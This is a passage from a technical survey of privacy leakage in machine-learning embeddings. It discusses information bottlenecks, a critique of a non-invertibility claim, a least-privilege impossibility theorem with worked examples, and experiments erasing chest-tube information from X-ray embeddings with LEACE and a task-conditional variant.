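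That is encouraging, because a language model needs far more of its input than a digit classifier does. But the server in this test has access to only the original model and the fine-tuned middle layers, not the customer's new first layers or the bottleneck. An adaptive attacker who obtained those, perhaps by posing as a customer or compromising one, could train an inverter on the protected hidden states. The earlier defenses for hidden states failed when the attacker could do this.

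*Beyond Homophily* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks of people or transactions. A graph neural network computes each person's vector partly from the vectors of that person's contacts, so the vectors can reveal who knows whom. The defense penalizes information about these links in every layer and randomly removes links during training. It made the links harder to reconstruct, including with the researchers' own new attack, and reduced accuracy only slightly. However, if friends tend to share the trait the network predicts, correct predictions alone reveal some of the links.

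In *Deep Privacy Funnel Model*, Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024) train a small network on top of a frozen face encoder to hide a chosen attribute in face templates. Raising α reduces leakage but usually makes recognition less accurate. Öztürk and colleagues later compared ten such methods, including this one, with their own method, TEMPER. In their tests, when new attackers could identify sex with at most 52.5% accuracy, TEMPER accepted 82.4% of genuine pairs and the earlier methods accepted at most 76.7%. Öztürk and colleagues also note that the privacy funnel's developers had reported recognition at a false-accept rate of one in ten, which is far too lenient for a passport gate. Evidently, a principled objective like the privacy funnel's does not guarantee a better trade-off than a well-chosen starting point and a simpler penalty like TEMPER's.

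### A claim of protection without lost accuracy

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) describes an encoder that a data owner runs on its own premises, sending only short vectors to the cloud. Samuelson, an executive at the company Integrated Quantum Technologies, claims that these vectors are impossible to invert and that the method preserves accuracy without adding noise or using encryption.

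The main demonstration uses a neural network to compress each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test collection, from 784 pixels to two numbers. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, then identifies the digit correctly 98.61% of the time, compared with 92.42% from the raw pixels. But only the first result has the benefit of a neural network, so a fair baseline would be a similar network without the compression.

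The apparent gain shrinks when a stronger classifier reads the raw data. On a credit-card dataset, the AUROC for predicting default was 0.779 with the encoder and 0.776 without it. For predicting a song's release year, the model explained about a third of the variation with or without the encoder. These results still support the more modest claim that an embedding of a few numbers can be enough for one narrow task, as the theory of minimal representations would predict.

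The proof of non-invertibility establishes little about privacy. It uses a theorem from topology to show that a continuous function from many dimensions to fewer must sometimes give different inputs the same output. The theorem also applies to an encoder that deletes one pixel from an image of a digit and passes on the other 783. Anyone could still read the digit from that encoder's output, even though they couldn't recover the missing pixel with certainty.

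Other steps in the argument are wrong. The paper applies the theorem to finite datasets, where it does not hold. A pair of 32-bit numbers can take about 10¹⁹ values, more than enough to give each of MNIST's 70,000 images its own vector. The paper also argues that an attacker who doesn't know how many numbers the original input contained faces infinite uncertainty, even if larger inputs become exponentially less likely. But the uncertainty can be finite in that case, because a sum such as 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … comes to 2.

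Samuelson also attacked the vectors, which is a more informative test. A decoder trained on matching pairs of vectors and inputs did no better than always guessing the average input on any of eight datasets. A stronger attack must exist for MNIST, because anyone who can read the digit from the vector can guess the average image of that digit, which is closer to the original than the average of all digits. On two other image datasets, the decoder did much worse than guessing the average, which also suggests it was poorly trained.

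The attribute tests have the same weakness. The attacker inferred an attribute significantly better than chance on two of the eight datasets. In both, the task answer determines the attribute, so no encoder could have prevented the leak. For MNIST, the attribute was whether the digit was odd, and the attacker was right about 86% of the time. Predicting the digit first and then checking whether it was odd would have been right at least 98.6% of the time. Because the attack missed part of a known leak, its failure on the other six datasets is only weak evidence that they are safe.

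A vector this small also leaves the cloud with little to do. In the MNIST example, the data owner's encoder does nearly all of the digit recognition, and the cloud model only has to divide a two-dimensional plane into ten regions. The owner could classify the digit locally and send only the answer, or send nothing. Model partitioning has the same problem. A phone that sends only what the task needs may have to run most of the model itself, even though one reason to split the model was to reduce the phone's computation.

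### Why minimality is hard to certify

A company that buys a bottleneck encoder will want to know how much information its embeddings hold, but for an ordinary network without noise, the mutual information between input and embedding, I(X;Z), is not a useful measure. Such a network always gives the same output for the same input, so, as Samuelson notes, I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the embedding, H(Z). If each of the 70,000 images has its own vector, both are about 16 bits when measured on that collection, the same as for the raw images. This value doesn't depend on how easily someone could recover the images from the vectors.

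With unlimited numerical precision, the mutual information between a continuous input and such an embedding is typically infinite. Analysts can get a finite number by rounding the vectors first, but the result depends on how coarsely they round.

If an encoder adds noise to its embeddings, an auditor can calculate an upper bound on how much they reveal about the input. The bound is the average KL penalty on new inputs, which depends on the means and spreads of the embeddings. If a task has ten equally common answers and the input determines the right one, a perfect classifier needs at least log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An average penalty of 4 bits would then mean that the encoder of a perfect classifier keeps at most about 0.7 bits of other information. For tasks with uncertain answers, such as many diagnoses, nobody knows the minimum, so the auditor can tell how much the embedding might reveal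 but not whether a better encoder could reveal less.

The guarantee applies only if the operator stores the noisy vector. Storing the mean instead makes repeated searches give the same results and makes comparisons more accurate, but the guarantee no longer holds. TEMPER draws random samples during training but stores the mean as the face template, so its protection is supported by tests with new attackers rather than by a bound. Storing several noisy embeddings of the same photo also weakens the guarantee, because an attacker can average them.

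Other ways of measuring information work more like attacks. Atashin and colleagues estimated I(S;Z) with MINE, which trains a network to distinguish real pairs of embeddings and secrets from shuffled ones. If the network is too small or has too few examples, the estimate comes out too low, just as a weak attack makes an embedding look safer than it is. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) proposes a substitute based on Fisher information, which depends on how strongly small changes in the input affect the output. Approximations like this can help compare defenses, but they can't guarantee that an attribute is gone.

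### What a minimal embedding can't do later

An encoder that keeps only what its current task needs may discard information that a later task needs. If the hospital in the two-bit example keeps only A and later wants to study smoking, it can recover B correctly for only 80% of patients, whereas the original scans would have shown it for all of them. Song and Shmatikov's re-purposing attack and a legitimate new use depend on the same surplus information, so a bottleneck that prevents one will often prevent the other.

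Wang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) that an encoder trained without labels can discard information that later tasks need. The encoder learns to match two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, and a minimal embedding keeps only what the two versions share. If one crop shows a bird's beak and the other doesn't, the encoder can drop the beak, though a later user may need it to identify the species. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training that increases the embedding's information about the input, whereas a bottleneck reduces it.

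A company could train a separate minimal encoder for each task, but this multiplies the training, storage and computation required. An attacker who obtains several sets of vectors can also combine them, and embeddings that each reveal one harmless fact about a person can together describe that person in detail.

Retraining an encoder is a lot of work even for a single task. Vectors from the old and new encoders are not comparable, so the company has to embed every item again, and it may no longer have the originals. Öztürk and colleagues leave the face encoder unchanged for this reason. Customers of a commercial encoder can't retrain it at all. Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel's approach also leaves the encoder unchanged, because their network takes finished embeddings as input. An operator could run its stored vectors through such a network and delete the old ones, but this would not protect copies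 that a thief already has.

### Whether a search engine needs everything

The bottleneck requires a definite task. A general search encoder doesn't obviously have one, since it must handle queries that aren't known during training. One lawyer may search for a client's name and another for a diagnosis mentioned in a witness statement. If any two different texts should rank differently for at least one possible query, a sufficient embedding must give each text its own vector. The minimal sufficient embedding then holds as much information as the text, so a bottleneck has nothing to remove.

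Even a much less demanding search engine would need a lot of information. Atashin and colleagues point out that tasks with more possible answers make an encoder divide its inputs more finely, which can increase leakage. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts about a person take 20 bits, enough to single out one person in a million. An index that supports twenty such filters therefore can't be anonymous, however well its developers train the encoder.

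But the argument is weaker than it seems for real search engines, because few users care about commas, capital letters, or whether a contract says "terminate" or "end". An embedding that gave paraphrases the same vector could serve most searches equally well and make word-for-word recovery impossible. It could also drop the stylistic habits that identify an anonymous author, which are sensitive and rarely useful for search.

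Experiments with page indexes suggest that search can work without much of the information that embeddings leak. Pooling the patch vectors discarded two thirds of them and sharply reduced what Liu, Zhang and Xiao's attack recovered, but barely affected search quality.

However, removing the wording would still leave the most sensitive content, because lawyers often search for a client's name, a diagnosis or a planned merger. The encoder has to distinguish clients to be useful for these searches, but this also reveals them to anyone who can run the same queries against a stolen index.

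How much a company can remove therefore depends on how it uses the encoder, and many companies use general encoders for narrow purposes. A support desk may only need to send each message to one of 30 departments, and recording that choice takes less than five bits. A company looking for copied images can do without much of the identity information, as George and colleagues' projection showed. Such companies could train a small bottleneck network on top of the general encoder and store only the bottleneck's output.

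For open-ended search, researchers could test the argument by training the same encoder with several values of β, measuring search quality on varied queries, and training a new vec2text inverter against each version. They would need to count recovered names and diagnoses as well as exact matches, because an encoder that had only learned to ignore wording would look safe if they counted exact matches alone.

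## A proof that useful representations leak beyond their task

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed that every program and user of a computer system should have only the access their job requires, a rule known as the principle of least privilege. Several research groups have suggested training encoders to follow it, so that an embedding supports its intended task and reveals nothing else. Stadler and colleagues expressed this goal as a mathematical condition and proved that, for many tasks, no training method can produce a useful embedding that strictly meets it. How much this matters in practice depends on which attributes count as sensitive and how uncertain the task answers are.

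### Usefulness and leakage in the same units

Stadler and colleagues define a privilege as the ability to learn the value of one attribute. Usefulness and leakage then both become questions about guessing. The utility of an embedding Z for a task with answer Y is

log₂ ( Pr[correct guess of Y from Z] / Pr[correct guess of Y without Z] ),

where someone without the embedding always guesses the most common answer. Raising accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task from 50% to 90% gives a utility of 0.85 bits. If a support desk can use an embedding to send 95% of messages to the right one of 30 equally busy departments, the utility is log₂(0.95 × 30), or 4.8 bits. The leakage about an attribute S follows from the same formula, with S in place of Y.

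The simplest version of the condition, which the researchers call unconditional, limits the leakage about every attribute other than Y to γ bits. This rules out useful embeddings almost by definition. Let S be a copy of the task answer, Y, changed at random in one case in a million. S is technically a different attribute from Y, but any embedding that predicts Y well also predicts S well.

Stadler and colleagues therefore prefer a version that permits fundamental leakage, which is whatever the task answer itself reveals. An embedding satisfies this least-privilege condition at γ if, for every attribute S,

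Pr[correct guess of S from Z and Y] ≤ 2^γ × Pr[correct guess of S from Y].

Beyond-task leakage is then at most γ bits. At γ = 1, for example, the embedding can at most double the success rate of an attacker who already knows the task answer. S can be any attribute that takes a finite number of values and depends on the input, the task answer and chance.

The main theorem assumes that every task answer is possible for every input, even if some combinations are extremely rare. Under this assumption, an embedding that satisfies the condition at γ has a utility of at most γ, and the same limit holds when utility is measured as mutual information, I(Z;Y). An embedding with γ = 0 would have to be independent of the input, and therefore useless.

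### Why knowing the answer doesn't help

The proof shows that, in the worst case, the second condition is no easier to meet than the unconditional one, even though it doesn't count what the answer itself reveals as leakage.

It relies on a measure called maximal leakage, which Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, developed for cases where a designer doesn't know which secret an eavesdropper wants. One of their examples is an eavesdropper who learns about a password from the timing of keystrokes sent over a network. Maximal leakage is the largest leakage about any attribute of the input, and it has a simple formula:

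log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z | x).

Each possible embedding z has a highest probability with which any single input x produces it. Adding these probabilities over all z and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the leakage in bits. A constant embedding gives a sum of 1, or zero bits. An embedding that always distinguishes eight groups of inputs gives a sum of 8, or three bits.

One attribute that leaks this much is a random tag drawn from a set unique to each input. Common inputs have larger sets, so that no tag is more likely than the rarest input. An attacker without the embedding has almost no chance of guessing the tag, but one who sees z can pick the input most likely to have produced it and guess one of that input's tags.

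If the attacker also knows the task answer y, the formula becomes

log₂ max_y Σ_z max P(z | x),

where the inner maximum runs only over inputs x that could have the answer y. But the theorem assumes that every input could have any answer, so knowing y excludes none of them. It may make some inputs much less likely, but the formula depends only on which inputs are possible. The maximal leakage is therefore the same with and without the answer.

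Finally, the task answer is itself an attribute that depends on the input and chance, so the utility cannot exceed the maximal leakage. An embedding that limits this leakage to γ therefore has a utility of at most γ.

### Ten tags

If we remove the smoking bit from the two-bit example, the input X is only whether a scan shows a shadow, and the radiologist's label Y still equals X 90% of the time. If the embedding is Z = X, the utility is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits.

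Define S as one of nine tags, chosen at random, when the label is right, and as a tenth tag when the label is wrong. The ten tags are equally common whatever the value of Y, so an attacker who knows only Y guesses S correctly 10% of the time.

An attacker who also has Z can see whether the label is right. When it is right, which is 90% of the time, the attacker guesses among nine tags and succeeds one time in nine, which adds 10 percentage points to the overall success rate. When it is wrong, the attacker knows that S is the tenth tag, which adds another 10 points. The success rate doubles to 20%, so the beyond-task leakage is 1 bit, more than the utility.

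The same construction works for rarer errors if the number of tags increases.

| Wrong labels | Tags | Utility (bits) | Tag guessed from Y | Tag guessed from Y and Z | Beyond-task leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.85 | 10% | 20% | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 |

The leakage stays at 1 bit however rare the errors are, but drops to zero if there are none. As errors become rarer, the attacker's actual gain shrinks from 10 percentage points to 0.1. Issa and colleagues defend the use of ratios because secrets such as passwords are already hard to guess, so even a large relative gain can look small as a difference. That makes sense for a password, but a hospital would reasonably care less about an attribute whose chance of discovery rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

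### Whether the tags are a fair test

The attacker learns only whether the label is wrong, but this can be sensitive even if nobody keeps such tags or wants to steal them. An insurer or a malpractice lawyer with both the labels and the embeddings could look for patients whose shadow the radiologist missed.

But the result depends on letting S vary with the errors in the label. If S may depend only on the scan and on chance unrelated to those errors, the beyond-task leakage in this example is at most log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, because an attacker who knows only Y can treat it as X and succeed at least 90% as often as one who knows X. This is far below the utility of 0.85 bits, so the theorem does not hold for this narrower class of attributes. Issa and colleagues acknowledge that their conditional measure is conservative in this respect and write that the narrower alternative appears much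 harder to analyze.

The appropriate class depends on where the labels come from. If annotators judge a photo without knowing anything else about the person, their mistakes should be unrelated to facts the photo doesn't show, so the narrower class covers traits such as the person's true age. If the label is a biopsy result, it depends on the patient's body as well as the scan. A gene that causes the disease but doesn't show on the scan would be related to the label even among patients with identical scans, so only the broader class would include it.

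Stadler and colleagues suggest that future work could limit the condition to attributes an attacker could identify efficiently. They point out that this would abandon the original promise that the embedding reveals nothing beyond the intended task.

### Leakage of ordinary face attributes

To see whether ordinary attributes leak as well, Stadler and colleagues used LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photos with labels such as "smiling", "attractive" and "pale skin". For each of 12 attributes, they trained a small image network to predict it and used the 256 numbers in the network's last hidden layer as the embedding. They tried to infer each of the other attributes from this embedding and averaged the results over five repetitions.

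The two attackers received a separate, labeled fifth of the photos. One knew only the task label and guessed the attribute most often found with it, which measures fundamental leakage. The other also had the embedding and trained a random forest of 50 trees.

For every task, beyond-task leakage exceeded the utility for at least one attribute. The network trained to recognize smiles made it easier to tell whether a person was labeled white, and the one trained on oval faces revealed a lot about gender. Stadler and colleagues then used gradient reversal to censor the attribute that leaked most in each network. Leakage of that attribute fell, but the leakage of some other attribute always exceeded the utility. In some cases, other attributes leaked more than they had before the censoring.

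They found similar results with a larger image network, with earlier layers, and with records of hospital stays in Texas. On census data, they used a different censoring method while training a network to predict income, and leakage exceeded utility for two of the four attributes they tested.

These experiments show that ordinary training and censoring leave a lot of unnecessary information in embeddings, but not how much of it is unavoidable. None of the methods penalized information about the input in general, as an information bottleneck does. A useful comparison would have been the classifier's yes-or-no output, which is just as accurate and probably reveals much less about most ordinary attributes than a 256-number embedding does.

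Comparing leakage with utility can also mislead, because both depend on how common each label is. If 90% of faces lack a feature, even a perfect classifier for it has a utility of only 0.15 bits. A modest leak about a more evenly split attribute can easily exceed that.

An attacker who sees only the label can also learn about a sensitive attribute. Faces labeled "attractive" were less often labeled male (correlation −0.31), so a correct attractiveness score by itself makes a person's gender slightly easier to guess. Someone who agreed only to be scored for attractiveness might not expect this. Stadler and colleagues recommend that companies test for such fundamental leakage of especially sensitive attributes and tell users what they find.

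### Are the labels uncertain enough?

Stadler and colleagues chose face attributes that they considered subjective, so that either label would be possible for any photo. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) provide evidence in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that such labels are often uncertain. Two annotators independently labeled 1,000 photos from CelebA, which uses the same 40 attributes as LFWA. They disagreed on 466 photos for "oval face" (coin flips would give about 500), 377 for "attractive", 141 for "smiling" and 23 for "male".

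The labels distributed with CelebA also vary. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of images that showed the same face in the same photo, apart from edits such as changes in brightness. The two copies had different labels for "attractive" in 482 pairs and for "male" in 12.

The theorem requires only that every photo has a nonzero chance of receiving either label. Disagreement on some photos doesn't prove this, since two people might disagree about a faint smile but never about a broad grin. No finite experiment could prove it for every input. In practice, though, someone can always click the wrong button, which is enough to put the chance above zero.

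The assumption is also stronger than necessary. Issa and colleagues' results imply that the theorem needs only a single answer that is possible for every input, because the conditional formula uses the worst-case answer. In a cancer screening program, for example, a doctor might overlook any tumor, so any scan could be labeled "healthy". The theorem would then apply even if no healthy patient were ever diagnosed with cancer.

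So the assumption probably holds for most labels that people assign. But this alone is little guide to the size of the harm. In the ten-tag example, an error rate of one in a thousand is enough for the theorem to apply fully, but the attacker gains very little in practice from the tags.

### Releasing the answer instead

The theorem does not apply when the input fully determines the task answer. For example, if the task is to tell whether an invoice exceeds $10,000, the owner can use the answer itself as the embedding. This embedding has the highest possible utility and satisfies the least-privilege condition at γ = 0, since it reveals nothing beyond the answer.

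But an owner who can compute the answer no longer needs to send anyone an embedding to get it, and releasing only the answers can't replace sharing embeddings for research. For example, a hospital that publishes only diagnoses fully satisfies the condition, but nobody can learn from those diagnoses how to diagnose new scans.

Even when the true answer is uncertain, the owner can do something similar by releasing the best prediction instead. A prediction computed without randomness is a function of the input, so it also satisfies the condition at γ = 0 if the permitted disclosure is the prediction rather than the true answer. In the ten-tag example, the best prediction of Y is X, so the embedding Z = X reveals nothing beyond the prediction.

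For many services, the prediction is the more sensible baseline. A company that returns a diagnosis necessarily knows what it returned, but it may never learn whether the diagnosis was correct. What the prediction reveals can still be harmful, but this baseline treats it as a consequence of providing the service rather than a defect of the encoder.

### How the condition compares with differential privacy

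Local differential privacy is a stricter guarantee, which an encoder can meet by adding randomness before it releases anything. For any two inputs x and x′ and any embedding z, it requires

P(z | x) ≤ 2^ε × P(z | x′).

When ε is small, every input would produce the released embedding with nearly the same probability, so the embedding reveals little about which input produced it.

This implies the least-privilege condition at γ = ε. For any fixed input x′, each term in the formula for maximal leakage is at most 2^ε × P(z | x′), and the probabilities P(z | x′) add up to 1. The sum of the terms is therefore at most 2^ε, and the maximal leakage is at most ε bits. Knowing the task answer can only narrow the set of inputs in the formula, so the beyond-task leakage is at most ε too.

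Low maximal leakage does not guarantee local differential privacy. Suppose there are a million possible patient records, and an encoder outputs the complete record one time in a million and a blank otherwise. Its maximal leakage is only about 1 bit, because the measure averages over outputs. But the encoder does not satisfy local differential privacy for any finite ε, because it never outputs one patient's record when given another's. Issa and colleagues recommend a worst-case measure when even a very unlikely disclosure is unacceptable, and give medical data as an example.

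The proofs by Stadler and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that least-privilege learning cannot offer an alternative to differential privacy that loses less utility. Both guarantees limit utility to the same number of bits, but an encoder with local differential privacy may fall well short of that limit. In the ten-tag example, the embedding Z = X satisfies the least-privilege condition at γ = 1 and predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Local differential privacy at ε = 1 requires flipping X at least a third of the time, which lowers accuracy to 63%. The least-privilege condition is thus a weaker guarantee that can preserve more utility. The theorem does rule out high utility with almost no leakage about anything else.

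### Hiding one attribute

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, had earlier proved a limit for a single attribute chosen in advance. They measure the attacker's advantage, Adv, as the difference between how often the attacker answers "smoker" for smokers and for nonsmokers, assuming smoking is the attribute to hide. For a yes-or-no task, the error rates in the two groups satisfy

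Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (d − √Adv)²,

provided that Adv is at most d². Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' task answers. It is 0 if each answer is equally common in both groups and 1 if the answer always reveals the group.

In the opening two-bit example, where 74% of smokers and 26% of nonsmokers have a positive label, d² is 0.17. Hiding smoking completely (Adv = 0) therefore means an average error of at least 4.3%. This bound is correct but uninformative, since even the best classifier is wrong in 10% of cases without hiding anything. The earlier embedding that hides smoking completely had an error rate of 34%.

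The two theorems establish different tradeoffs between privacy and usefulness. Zhao and colleagues require the embedding to conceal even what the task answer reveals about an attribute. Their limit comes from this fundamental leakage, so it disappears if the attribute is unrelated to the answer. Stadler and colleagues permit fundamental leakage but protect every possible attribute at once. An embedding might therefore hide whether someone smokes without becoming less useful for its task, yet still violate the least-privilege condition by revealing another attribute.

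Experiments with single attributes are accordingly more encouraging. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) reports that released data kept some utility even with zero leakage about one chosen secret, probably because the secret was only loosely related to the task. Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of hiding attributes in census records and photos of faces. Adversarial training gave the best trade-offs, while methods based on differential privacy either lost much more accuracy or left the attribute exposed.

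He and colleagues cite the theorem and respond by narrowing the goal to a single specified attribute. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that some attribute will leak, which may not be the one the hospital cares about.

### How far ordinary embeddings are from the limit

The theorem sets a minimum for worst-case leakage, and two equally useful embeddings can exceed it by very different amounts. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) studied data that robots export for navigation and found that some representations were equally useful by its criteria but carried substantially different privacy risks.

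In the support desk example, sending 95% of messages to the right one of 30 departments has a utility of 4.8 bits. If a clerk could misfile any message, the theorem implies that the worst-case leakage is also at least 4.8 bits. An embedding that records only the predicted department leaks at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, while a general text encoder that gives every possible 32-token message its own vector leaks about 480 bits.

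## Erasing one attribute from finished chest X-ray embeddings

Even if embeddings unavoidably leak some information beyond their task, a hospital may be able to hide the one attribute it worries about. Concept erasure changes finished embeddings, but not the encoder, so that models of a given class, such as linear classifiers, can no longer predict that attribute. He et al. tested this on a hard case, in which a hospital shares chest X-ray embeddings for detecting collapsed lungs and wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. Doctors insert such tubes to drain the air around a collapsed lung, so a tube reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment.

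The X-rays come from CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand on which experts marked collapsed lungs and tubes. A tube appears in 39% of the images that show a collapsed lung and in 1% of the others, so the diagnosis alone reveals a lot about treatment. This is fundamental leakage, which the hospital accepts when it shares the data for this task. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) calls such guessing from known correlations imputation, and found that several published attacks on trained models did no better than imputation.

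The attacker could be a participating hospital that knows from its own records which of its patients had a tube and wants to find out which patients at the other hospitals had one.

### Making two averages equal

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, gives patients with and without a tube the same average embedding. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to stop every linear predictor from beating a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss (the kind of error measure that logistic regression minimizes). With such a loss, a linear predictor can't do better on the real vectors than it would if each vector were replaced by its group's average. If the two averages are the same, the predictor would then give every patient the same output, which is no better than a constant guess.

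Many transformations would equalize the averages. LEACE uses the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ).

In this formula, x is an embedding, μ is the average embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embeddings varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula subtracts μ from x and multiplies by Σ^−½, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P keeps only the component along the line that joins the two groups' averages. Multiplying by Σ^½ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. For an attribute with two values, this removes a single direction.

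Erasing one attribute can reduce accuracy on other tasks only slightly. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of short biographies, a linear model's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Why the diagnosis suffers and the tube remains

Collapsed lungs and tubes are harder to separate. Suppose an embedding consists of just two numbers: L is 1 if the lung has collapsed and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 if there is a tube and 0 otherwise. In CANDID-PTX, 88% of X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, a difference of β = 0.77. LEACE leaves only L − 0.77T, because this is the only combination of L and T, apart from rescaling, that has the same average for X-rays with and without a tube.

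| X-ray | L, before erasure | L − 0.77T, after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| Collapsed lung and tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| Tube, no collapsed lung | 0 | −0.77 |

The remaining number averages 0.11 with or without a tube, so a linear attacker who sees only this number learns nothing about the tube. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a tube lowers the number by 0.77, so an attacker who knows the diagnosis can tell whether the patient has a tube. The diagnosis is also harder to detect, because a patient with a treated collapsed lung scores 0.23, close to the 0 of a patient with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube, and real embeddings are noisy enough for a linear model to confuse the two.

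He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the diagnosis and the attribute each have two values, all four combinations occur, and the two are associated. If the average embedding is the same with and without a tube, then any linear score whose average differs between the two diagnoses must also have different averages with and without a tube among patients with at least one of the diagnoses.

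If a score averages g₁ for collapsed lungs and g₀ for other X-rays, whether or not there is a tube, then its averages for patients with and without a tube differ by β(g₁ − g₀). LEACE forces this difference to zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score does not distinguish collapsed lungs from other X-rays on average.

A more thorough eraser does not help. If the embedding is independent of the tube, any score, linear or not, that is independent of the tube among patients with the same diagnosis must also be independent of the diagnosis. This applies to the method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), which guarantees complete erasure if the designer knows how often each of a finite list of embeddings occurs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025)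 modifies LEACE to protect the embedding's linear relationship with the task answer. The tube is still detectable within at least one diagnosis group, and in He and colleagues' tests, linear models retrained on these embeddings performed almost the same as those retrained on LEACE embeddings.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose a variant, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), that equalizes the average embeddings with and without a tube separately among patients with a collapsed lung and among those without one. It does not equalize them across all patients, because the remaining difference reflects what the diagnosis itself reveals about whether a patient has a tube.

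The formula is the same except that P now covers two directions. One is the difference between embeddings with and without a tube among patients with a collapsed lung, and the other is the same difference among everyone else. In the two-number example, both directions are T, so TC-LEACE removes T and leaves L intact. An attacker can then infer a tube only through the diagnosis.

The hospital needs labels for both the diagnosis and the tube to compute the transformation. It can then apply the same formula to every embedding without either label. The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to compute the transformation, and only for linear predictors.

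### Results on the X-rays

He and colleagues computed the erasers on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third. Their encoders were RAD-DINO, trained on chest X-rays; BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text; and DINOv2, trained on general images. The attackers were logistic regression, which is linear, and a small neural network.

The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO, with 0.5 being chance. The rows for treated and untreated collapsed lungs show how well the linear model distinguishes each from X-rays with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube. In the rows marked "same diagnosis", the attacker knows the diagnosis, and the score covers only comparisons between patients who share it.

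| What the model predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Treated collapsed lung, linear model | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated collapsed lung, linear model | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, better attacker in validation | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
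| Tube, all patients, diagnosis not given | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE made treated collapsed lungs harder to detect than untreated ones, as the two-number example predicts. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear model's loss in accuracy, but it hid the tube no better than LEACE did, so it offered no extra privacy in this test.

LEACE also made *untreated* collapsed lungs harder to detect, and TC-LEACE did less damage there too. These cases arguably matter more, because doctors already know about the collapsed lungs they have treated. A model that relies on the tubes used for treatment can also look better than it is. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that most of the X-rays labeled with a collapsed lung in another large collection contained a tube,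 and that a classifier did far worse on those without one.

The choice of eraser matters much less to a recipient who trains a neural network, because neural networks lost only about 0.02 with either method. LEACE had kept linear models from using much of the diagnostic signal, but that signal was still in the embeddings.

The other two encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, gave similar results. For both, LEACE lowered the linear model's AUROC for collapsed lungs by about 0.17, and TC-LEACE lowered it by about 0.04. The neural attacker's AUROC for tubes within a diagnosis fell from 0.81 to 0.72 for DINOv2 and from 0.80 to 0.73 for BiomedCLIP after LEACE. It was about the same after TC-LEACE.

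A hospital can estimate the damage in advance. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the diagnosis shifts them equally with and without a tube, LEACE changes the AUROC for telling treated collapsed lungs from X-rays with neither to

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Δ is the distance between the two diagnoses' average scores, in standard deviations. An original AUROC of 0.886 for untreated lungs corresponds to Δ = 1.7, which gives 0.61, the value that He and colleagues measured. Such a close match is partly luck. Their fuller version of the estimate put the loss from comparing patients with different tube status at 0.146, when it was actually 0.128.

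### How an audit can miss the leak

The LEACE embeddings pass two common audits. In one, the hospital trains a linear classifier to detect tubes on the same embeddings it used to compute the eraser. The AUROC was exactly 0.5 for every encoder, but LEACE guarantees this result no matter how much a neural network could still recover.

The other audit compares an attack with what the diagnosis alone reveals. Guessing "tube" whenever the lung has collapsed gives an AUROC of 0.5 + β/2, or 0.886. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attack on the LEACE embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.771, so the embeddings do reveal something about tubes that the diagnosis doesn't. The audit misses this because the attack's AUROC across all patients was only 0.804, which is below 0.886.

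This can happen because the overall AUROC mostly compares patients with different diagnoses. In CANDID-PTX, only about a fifth of the pairs of one patient with a tube and one without share a diagnosis. LEACE weakens the link between diagnosis and tube that helps distinguish the other four fifths, so the overall AUROC falls even though the tube can still be detected among patients who share a diagnosis. TC-LEACE would also look leakier in the same audit, at 0.857, because it keeps the information about the tube that the diagnosis reveals anyway. An attack that scores above 0.886 proves beyond-task leakage, but a lower score is inconclusive.

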